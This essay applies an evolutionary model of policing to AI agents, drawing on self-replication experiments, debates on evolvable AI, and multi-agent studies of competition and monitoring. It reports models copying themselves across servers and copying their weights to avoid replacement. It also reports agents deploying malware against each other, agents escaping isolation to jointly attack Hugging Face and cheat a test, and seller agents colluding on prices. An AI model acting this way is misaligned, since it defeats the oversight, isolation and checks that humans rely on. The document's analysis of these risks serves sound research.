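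In one run, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland, and from there to India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But each server had one simple flaw and no other defences. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

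The agents in these tests copied themselves because researchers told them to. Air and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. In a 2024 study, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.

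A copy also needs a computer powerful enough to run it. Each of the smaller Qwen models ran on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Such processors are expensive and limited in number, so copies that spread freely would have to compete for them, as herders compete for a pasture.

Smaller models would have many more places to run. In October 2026 Anthropic said that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices. According to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests without some of the usual security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection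 that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Frank's model requires a complete copy that can make another, and if the objection is right, the devices did not hold one.

### What a copy inherits

Copying a file of weights normally reproduces it exactly. A population of exact copies has no differences for selection to act on, so it can neither evolve policing nor lose policing that its founder had.

Selection can act on language models that copy themselves. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested ways of copying that leave room for variation. In one, a tiny language model writes out from memory a program that builds a new model and trains it to write out the same program, so any writing errors become inherited mutations. Hintze started a population of 100 such models, each with the same amount of computing. Each model could use the computing left over from its own training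 to produce offspring. At first, 5.5% of offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations 92% were, because two mutations that improved training had spread through the population.

In another experiment, models copied their own weights with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. In twelve populations at that rate, models instead disabled the line of code that made the mutations and then copied themselves exactly. Most mutations damage the ability to copy, so selection favours accuracy. Unlike organisms, language models can reduce their mutation rate to zero, which stops their evolution.

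These models had at most 1.2 million parameters. Hintze had a real model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a new one from scratch. After two days on a rented processor, the new model had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. For now, large models can copy themselves exactly and cheaply, but copying with variation is very expensive and loses much of the parent's ability.

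Agents can also pass on things other than weights. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour). In the run from Canada to India, each agent gave its copy the same instructions it had received.

Instructions alone can make identical models compete. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three instances of one Claude model. Each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and none initially had information that the others existed. Within four hours each had concluded that the others were deliberately blocking its work, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another. If such agents passed their tasks on to their copies, members of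 a lineage could compete fiercely even if their weights never changed.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators ask whether an AI system "can become a lineage". They would check for five properties: copying without human help, inheritance, variation, selection, and access to an environment such as cloud computing. None of these properties involves groups, but policing in Frank's model can spread only because some groups do better than others.

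### Groups that leave descendants

One of Hintze's populations shows what can happen without competition between groups. Its program selected the parents that used the fewest resources to copy themselves, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant with broken training settings used extremely few resources and filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in generation 18. The mutant resembles the parasitic molecule that fills an early cell, but there were no other populations whose descendants could replace the one it ruined.

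AI agents often work in teams, but a successful team does not ordinarily produce new teams that inherit its members' traits. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as persisting without descent, because developers retrain and update them but the models do not reproduce. He considers three ways in which humans and AI might nevertheless become a new kind of evolutionary individual:

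- AI systems that do not reproduce could change which humans do well, so that selection begins to act on humans and AI together.
- AI lineages that reproduce on their own could form partnerships with humans, as bacteria do with animals.
- Children could inherit AI systems shaped by their parents, so that the combination of human and AI reproduces.

Rainey expects partnerships with independent AI lineages to create conflicts of interest, which would call for policing, sanctions or choosing partners. Such partnerships are more like the one between the squid and its glowing bacteria in Ågren and colleagues' models than like Frank's group of equals.

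Rainey's example of firms comes closer to Frank's groups. Firms vary and compete, but they do not usually have offspring. Rainey speculates that if a firm stored its routines and knowledge in AI systems, people could copy those systems into new firms that resembled the original, and market competition would then favour the firms with the most such descendants. His earlier article, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey 2023), makes the more general point that outside structures can impose inherited differences in success between groups.

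A developer could impose these conditions by running many teams and copying the agents that do well. Whether policing spreads then depends on how the developer chooses which agents to copy. Suppose teams of five unrelated agents share a fixed amount of computing power, and Frank's equation gives each agent's output.

- If the developer copies agents in proportion to their own output, whichever team they come from, the result is Frank's model unchanged. Competitiveness rises to 0.8, and policing can start if it costs less than 0.8.
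- If the developer copies whole teams in proportion to their total output, an agent gains nothing by taking work or computing power from its teammates. Competitiveness falls to zero, and policing has nothing to suppress.
- If the developer copies only the best agent in each team, the team's total output does not count. Competitiveness rises until teams produce nothing, and an agent that gives up any output to police its teammates falls behind them.

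Copying whole teams resembles fair meiosis because both remove the reward for competing within the group. A developer who allows agents to be copied only as whole teams does not need the agents to police one another.

### Breeders and open ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans control copying, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Living Library, selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

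Their evidence for that warning includes Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how programs in Tierra copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, with no outside definition of success. Parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbours, and their hosts then evolved resistance. Cooperative programs appeared later, and cheats invaded them too. Tierra meets the conditions for copying, inheritance and selection, so it is good evidence that competition of the kind Frank modelled can evolve in software, but much weaker evidence about language models, which are millions of times larger and mostly copy exactly.

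Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that controlled breeding of AI could turn into an ecosystem. Selecting cows for milk did not help them escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken human control. Anyone can copy and modify a model with open weights, so a company that selects for docility cannot stop criminals or social media platforms from selecting for other traits. Imperfect control of copying also favours variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

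Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his PNAS commentary, replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops, and because their aims differed, the breeds were less likely to all evolve in the same direction. A criminal who selects agents for hacking skill causes harm, but the harm serves a human purpose. Boudry also examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present as a step towards open-ended evolution. Which of its agents produce offspring depends mainly on their scores on coding tests that humans chose. Companies retrain models that deceive, so deception currently reduces a model's success.

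In July 2026 Müller and colleagues answered that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its behaviour, and that this can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, noted that breeders worked this way before they understood genes. He added that a language model has no stake in whether its deceptions succeed, because its success at deceiving does not affect how many copies of it people make.

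The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying observed so far "is not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without supervision, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long contest between such agents and those hunting them, as with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe.

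Boudry has the stronger case about 2026, since neither side identifies a population of AI agents in which a trait is spreading through unsupervised copying. His distinction between human and blind selection matters less for policing, because Frank's equation applies whether a user, a market or an unattended server makes the copies, as long as agents that take more from their neighbours end up with more copies. The argument that existing agents lack the necessary abilities has also weakened. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article described known agents as incapable of full self-replication, but Air and colleagues published their results afterwards, on 7 May.

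### What survives when the assumptions fail

If AI agents did come to form competing lineages, they would still break several assumptions that hold reasonably well for cells and insects.

| Assumption in the biological models | What AI agents could do | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies inherit only what their parents inherited | Inherit what their parents learned | The invasion condition, if copies rarely lose policing |
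| Traits change in small steps | Redesign themselves in one step | The invasion condition, with a stricter limit |
| Policing begins as a rare mutation | Start with policing that a designer installed | The condition for policing to last |
| Selection determines behaviour | Choose behaviour by predicting its results | The same end states for self-interested agents, and new ones through agreements |
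| The rules of copying stay fixed | Change how they copy and what they pursue | No end state for certain |

Some agents can already improve themselves while they work. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. A copy that received these refinements would inherit acquired traits, which HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists among the reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. A population could then change both through selection and through changes in traits between parent and copy. Frank's invasion condition covers only selection. When relatedness and the policing cost are both 0.1, a rare mutant with a policing effort of 0.1 leaves about 8% more descendants than average. If copies can unlearn policing, the mutant's policing spreads only if fewer than about 7% of them do so in each generation.

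Large changes make Frank's condition stricter, as they do for mutants that police at full effort from the start. The difference is slight when the model's cost of policing is low, but at a cost of 0.4 the limit on relatedness falls from 0.60 to 0.33, so a complete redesign would often fail where gradual change would succeed. Frank's calculation also treats competing and policing as varying independently. This is a bigger problem, because the calculation does not cover a redesign that changes both traits together, for example by producing an agent that suppresses its rivals and exempts itself.

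When a designer installs policing in every agent, there is no need to explain how it started, but it may not last. Exact copying would preserve it, whereas with inexact copying, a trait that selection ignores decays. One of Hintze's lineages began with 100 memorised facts that did not affect its success, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them.

Under Frank's assumptions, selection can also work against installed policing, which is least secure among agents that compete least. Full policing lasts only while competitiveness stays above a minimum, which is 1.11 when relatedness and cost are both 0.1. If a developer had trained the agents to a moderate competitiveness of 0.5, policing would decline until the agents competed harder, and would then recover.

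Agents might also police because they foresee the benefit, without generations of selection. A self-interested agent that calculates its own payoff correctly reaches the same result as selection among strangers, because both depend on how a change in one member's behaviour affects that member's own payoff.

Foresight also makes agreements possible. Twenty strangers facing a fixed policing cost of 0.1 could not start policing one at a time, but they could agree to police fully and raise their fitness from 0.05 to 0.90. At the competitiveness they started with, however, any one of them could then do better by quietly policing less, so the agreement would need enforcement.

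### Replicators that choose how many copies to make

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) attempts a formal theory of such agents. It defines a "strategic replicator" as a lineage that pursues goals, controls a budget of resources such as computing power and money, and can start and stop copies of itself. Lineages that perform better, usually measured by their return on computing power, gain capacity at the expense of others. The lineage makes the decisions and uses its individual copies as temporary workers.

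The theory assumes that resources are limited, so that one lineage's use leaves less for others, and that lineages choose their mix of agents by expected benefit. Its other basic assumptions are that performance determines growth, selection favours better performers, and innovations are rare. Vallier derives from these assumptions that inferior types of agent disappear, and that the best mix generally has no more types than there are limits on it, such as a cap on memory or money.

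Vallier also finds that average fitness rises until the population settles, if lineages affect one another only weakly. Policing matters most when they affect one another strongly. In Frank's model without policing, members harm one another severely, and average fitness falls from 1 to r as competitiveness spreads. Vallier's result is therefore little reassurance about agents that share a limited resource.

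The conclusion about self-modification applies more directly. Vallier argues that if agents can change their goals, the rules of selection or the means of copying without restriction, they can leave any stable state. Full policing in Frank's model is stable against small changes in how much members compete and police, but that stability does not protect it against an agent that rewrites the process by which others detect it. Vallier proposes limiting which changes agents can make to themselves, which is close to the proposal by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that humans should approve any copying.

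Letting the agents vote on such limits would create another problem. Vallier argues that no voting system can both meet the standard fairness requirements and resist a member that copies itself to gain votes. A group of agents that elected its police would first need some way to control copying.

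## Relatedness, group size and policing cost among AI copies

Frank wrote his model for organisms, so applying it to AI agents means deciding what each parameter would measure in software. Vallier has taken one step by including Hamilton's rule in the theory of lineages that choose how many copies to make. Besides relatedness, policing depends on how hard members already compete, how many of them there are and how many resources checking uses. Matching those quantities to features of AI agents is an inference from Frank's model, and the resulting numbers indicate the direction of the effects it predicts and do not describe how agents behave today. They also assume that agents that get more done leave more copies, which is hardly true of AI agents yet.

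### Why identical weights do not make relatedness 1

Relatedness in Frank's model is a slope for a particular trait, such as how much computing time an agent claims, so identical weights do not by themselves give copies of one model a relatedness of 1. If every agent in the population claims the same amount, relatedness is undefined. If agents differ, relatedness depends on whether the differences lie mainly between groups or within them.

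Suppose 100 teams of 20 agents all run on the same weights. Each agent has an instruction about how much of the team's computing budget to claim, and passes it on to its copies. If each team has one user, who gives all 20 agents the same instruction, every agent on a team claims the same share and relatedness is 1. If every agent has a different user and a different instruction, its 19 teammates are no more similar to it than agents on other teams are, and relatedness is 1/20, or 0.05. Without policing, Frank's model predicts no competition in the teams with one user and a competitiveness of 0.95 in the teams with 20 users.

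*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of nine language-model agents that could request A, request B or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts. In the other, each saw a different number. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. About as many agents chose A when the numbers within a group differed (158 of 216) as when they matched (160 of 216). But with different numbers, choices varied more within groups, and nine groups completed all their jobs. The agents did not inherit these choices, so the result illustrates only how context can move variation from between groups to within them.

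Memories and later training can also make copies that started out identical diverge. To estimate relatedness, a researcher would have to record the trait in many groups and fit the regression line, rather than only compare the copies' weights.

Agents in similar contexts often behave alike. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started on the same game project at the same time gave their working version of the code the same name. But resemblance did not lead to restraint in another of Anthropic's experiments, where agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Frank's clones hold back because selection has removed lineages that ruined their own groups, and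 language models have no such history.

AI copies could arrive at their level of competitiveness by reasoning instead of by selection. In a team of 20 identical copies, if each agent treats the others' behaviour as fixed, Frank's equation gives a competitiveness of 0.95 and a fitness of 0.05 for each copy. An agent that takes into account that the other 19 will decide exactly as it does would choose a competitiveness of zero, and each copy would have a fitness of 1. The flooded queue looks much more like the result of agents treating others' behaviour as fixed.

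### A team with outsiders

The models give definite limits once we specify who is in each group. Suppose that an agent founds a team of 20 by copying itself, along with its instructions, and that every team has a different founder. A proportion m of the members come from other lineages, unrelated to the founder or to one another. Two different members then resemble each other only if both descend from the founder, which has a probability of about (1 − m)². Relatedness is

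r = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)(1 − m)²

If a tenth of the members are outsiders, r is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.81, or about 0.82. For policing to start, a proportional cost must be below 1 − r, and a fixed cost must be below r(1 − r). The table is based on these two conditions.

| Proportion of outsiders | Relatedness | Highest proportional cost (also competitiveness without policing) | Highest fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
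| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A team of pure copies has nothing to police, but a few outsiders are enough to make low-cost policing worthwhile. As the share of outsiders grows, the highest proportional cost at which policing is worthwhile keeps rising. The highest fixed cost peaks at 0.25, when about 31% of members are outsiders, and then falls. Copies whose instructions or memories have changed also act as outsiders, like mutant cells in a body.

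The result depends on both assumptions about lineages. If half of each team descends from the founder and the other half from one other lineage, with a different pair of lineages in each team, relatedness rises from 0.29 to 0.525 and the limit on a proportional cost falls from 0.71 to 0.475.

The assumption that every team has a different founder matters even more. If the same lineage supplies 90% of the agents in the population and agents join teams at random, teams hardly differ from one another and relatedness falls to 0.05. The limits are then those in the bottom row of the table, even though each team looks like one in which a tenth of the agents are outsiders. If a few popular models supply most agents, the number of teammates that share a model is therefore a poor guide to relatedness.

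Software also makes it easy for relatedness to differ between traits. A platform could install one policing routine in all 20 agents of a team while each agent still competes for its own user. Relatedness is then 1 for policing and 0.05 for competitiveness. Policing with a fixed cost starts when relatedness in policing, multiplied by competitiveness, exceeds the cost, so the highest cost at which policing can start rises from about 0.05 to 0.95. The routine could spread even if checking had a high cost, as long as some teams had it, others lacked it, and the more productive teams left more copies.

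### How many agents, and how many checks

Group size is the easiest parameter to measure, because it is a count of the agents that draw on one resource and can check one another. Agents can also change it easily by copying themselves. Under full policing in Frank's model, members share resources equally, so an agent in a group of 20 that makes one copy of itself raises its lineage's share from 1/20 (5%) to 2/21 (9.5%). Frank's equation includes no limit on copying, so policing among AI agents would have to control copying as well as greed.

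In the team where a tenth of the members are outsiders, going from 20 members to 100 lowers relatedness only from 0.82 to 0.81. Size matters more because it changes the amount of checking. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that an agent uses 0.5% of its computing budget to check one other agent.

| Arrangement | Checks, 20 agents | Checks, 100 agents | Budget used per agent, 20 agents | Budget used per agent, 100 agents | Agents that nobody checks |
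|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent checks every other | 380 | 9,900 | 9.5% | 49.5% | none |
| Every agent checks two others at random | 40 | 200 | 1% | 1% | 12–13% |
| One shared checker, with the cost split equally | 20 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | none |

If the cost is proportional, policing can start among strangers under all three arrangements, because the cost limit is 95% for 20 agents and 99% for 100. If the cost is fixed, the limit drops to 4.75% for 20 agents and 0.99% for 100. Checking every pair then exceeds the limit at both sizes. Random checking stays within it for 20 agents but slightly exceeds it for 100, while a shared checker stays within it at both sizes.

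If agents share a checker, the problem becomes who provides the resources for it. A volunteer that checked 99 others alone would use half its budget and get a hundredth of the benefit. A platform could instead require every agent to contribute, as a Swiss canton does through taxes.

### What checking costs

For an AI agent, the cost of policing is mainly the computing time it spends reading what others have done. This cost is fixed if the agent could spend the time on another job, as it is for an animal that can feed outside its group's territory. Computing time has a market price, so it is probably better to treat the cost as fixed in most cases.

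Reading agents' transcripts can be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how agents that OpenAI was testing came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Over six days, three researchers used AI agents and roughly $400,000 of computing credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about $300 per transcript, though a routine check would not need to be nearly as thorough.

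False alarms hurt the whole group, whereas the computing time spent on checking hurts only the agent that checks. If full policing also stops a proportion f of honest work, the limit on a proportional cost falls from 1 − r to 1 − r − fr. With f at 0.05, the limit falls from 0.18 to 0.14 for the team with 10% outsiders, but only from 0.71 to 0.70 for the team with 50% outsiders. False alarms matter most among close copies, which have a lot of honest work to lose and little competition to stop. If false alarms destroyed more than about 22% of honest work, policing could not start in the team with 10% outsiders even if checking used no computing time. Stopping a job halfway also wastes the computing already spent on it, which raises f.

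A team with one good checker can run as many copies of it as it can pay for, but the copies miss the same violations. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that when one instance of a model goes wrong in some context, others are likely to follow, and that monitors should therefore be different models, ideally from different families. Three checkers that each miss a fifth of violations would together miss fewer than one in a hundred if their errors were independent, but still a fifth if their blind spots were identical. With shared blind spots, selection would favour whatever forms of competition the checkers overlook.

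METR's investigation gives some support to this concern. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. METR did not establish that the shared model caused this, and a checker from another family might have made the same mistake.

In the worked case, a checker from another family counts as an outsider only if it competes for the team's resources. A checker with its own budget leaves relatedness unchanged, but it also has no share in the team's output. Under Frank's model, it therefore has no incentive to check, so someone else has to provide one.

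### What agents compete for

Competitiveness and group productivity require a shared resource and a measure of output, and Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built a test with both in *Worse Together*. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and all the agents drew on one overnight computing budget that was too small for every job. Agents could start jobs and could shrink or stop other agents' jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a proportion of the best possible total, a fair counterpart to Frank's group productivity.

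Teams whose agents could message one another reached 30% of the best total with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams without messages reached 7% and 2%, respectively. A single agent acting for all the users reached 64% and 32%, so the task was hard even without divided interests. Only the gap between the teams and the single agent can be due to divided interests.

Part of that difference looks like overgrazing of a shared pasture, because larger teams spent more on jobs that never finished. Another part looks like inactivity, whereas in Frank's model large groups of strangers do badly because members compete too hard. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, and for one of the GPT models it fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not be the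 only cause, but a measure of competitiveness based on greed alone would miss the agents that did nothing.

Competing and policing can also be hard to tell apart in practice. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did so. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent that stops a low-value job may be policing the budget, or it may be clearing space for its own jobs. In Frank's equation, policing shares resources equally while competing takes a larger share, so a researcher could distinguish them by tracking who used the budget that each stopped job released.

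Force can stop the fighting, but it raises the same problem because the winner takes everything. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents that had to rewrite one program in different languages, some runs ended when one agent locked the others out. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

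None of these numbers gives c, the cost of policing per unit of competition suppressed, but games could be used to estimate it. Paliskara and colleagues mention two test suites, GovSim (2024), on the sustainable use of a shared resource, and CoopEval (2026), on mechanisms that sustain cooperation. To estimate c, a game would have to let agents give up part of their own payoff to stop a neighbour from competing, and record how much they give up and how far competition falls as a result.

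### Do agents in teams check one another?

Researchers have observed some checking among agents, but never where an agent's success determined how many copies of it would exist. The evidence therefore covers how current models behave in groups, not the effects of selection.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. Each agent or team had to build a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and measured the share of sepsis cases the programs caught among 100 test patients.

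The teams put less weight on safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The team members had a common goal and nothing to gain from one another, so competition in Frank's sense cannot explain the difference.

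The teams lacked checking. Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than an agent working alone. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Programmers tended to stay within their own part of the work even when they saw a problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The outcome resembles free riding on policing, but the cause is probably different, because an agent told to write one module is following instructions when it leaves the rest alone.

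Mutual checking, the arrangement closest to Frank's model, did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried having programmers review one another's work, assigning each programmer a reviewer, and sending all work to the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems. They also told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole program's safety. A named safety lead with the manager's permission to change any file worked well on three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

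The result is closer to the macaques than to Frank's groups of equals, since one member with authority achieved what eight with shared responsibility did not. But the lead got its authority from an instruction and had the same weights as the other agents. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models were from the Claude family, so the advantage of a named lead may not hold for other families.

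Leads also helped where agents served different users. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget, scores rose at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams with a lead beat the single agent that acted for everyone, except in the largest teams. This happened whether the lead had sole power to change jobs or could only advise. A lead that only advises cannot suppress anything by force, so much of the improvement probably came from coordination.

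In another of their settings, agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and often committed before reading messages from the others. Letting only a lead agent check out worked no better than rerunning the failed attempts. A software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed runs with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for a rerun. Such a rule places very little burden on members and none can opt out, so it resembles fair meiosis more than policing.

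The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed checks without anyone telling them to. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. According to METR, they assigned owners to shared files and used the words HOLD, STOP and VETO to halt one another's actions. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto and only then replaced the file. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and some ignored holds altogether. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages so that others could verify who had given an order. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

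METR noticed no free riding. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky tests for the group, and others pressed a reluctant agent to keep its promise to do the same. About 95% of the agents ran on one model, but that figure is not their relatedness, because relatedness is a slope measured across several groups and these agents formed only one.

### Whose order the police keep

The agents' checks on each other served the group's aim of cheating on the test OpenAI had set them. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably also took part in the attack. One agent decided not to join, but METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, and none did.

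Police in Frank's model suppress whatever lowers the group's productivity, whether or not outsiders would want it suppressed. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, for example, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale prices, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Undercutting lowers such a group's joint profit, so policing would mean punishing a seller who offered customers a better price.

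Whoever decides which groups leave copies therefore also decides what policing protects. The table sets out how the parameters carry over.

| Parameter | Meaning in the biological models | Counterpart among AI agents | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness (r) | Slope of the group's average trait on one member's | The same slope, for traits that copies inherit through weights, instructions or memory | Well as a definition, but identical weights do not reveal it, and it has no value when nothing varies |
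| Group size (N) | Number of members that compete with and police one another | Agents that share a budget, a queue or a body of code | Well as a count, but agents can change it by copying themselves |
| Cost of policing (c) | Fitness a member loses per unit of policing effort | Computing time spent on checking | Partly: often fixed, and false alarms add a loss that the whole group bears |
| Policing effort (a) | Average effort, equal to the proportion of competition suppressed | Proportion of competitive acts that checks stop | Poorly if checkers share blind spots, because extra checks then stop little more |
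| Competitiveness (z) | Investment in taking a larger share | Claims on shared computing, and interference with others' work | Partly: interference can be competing or policing, and inactivity does not fit |
| Group productivity | Resources to share, or output of offspring | Value of the work a team completes | Only where more productive teams leave more copies |
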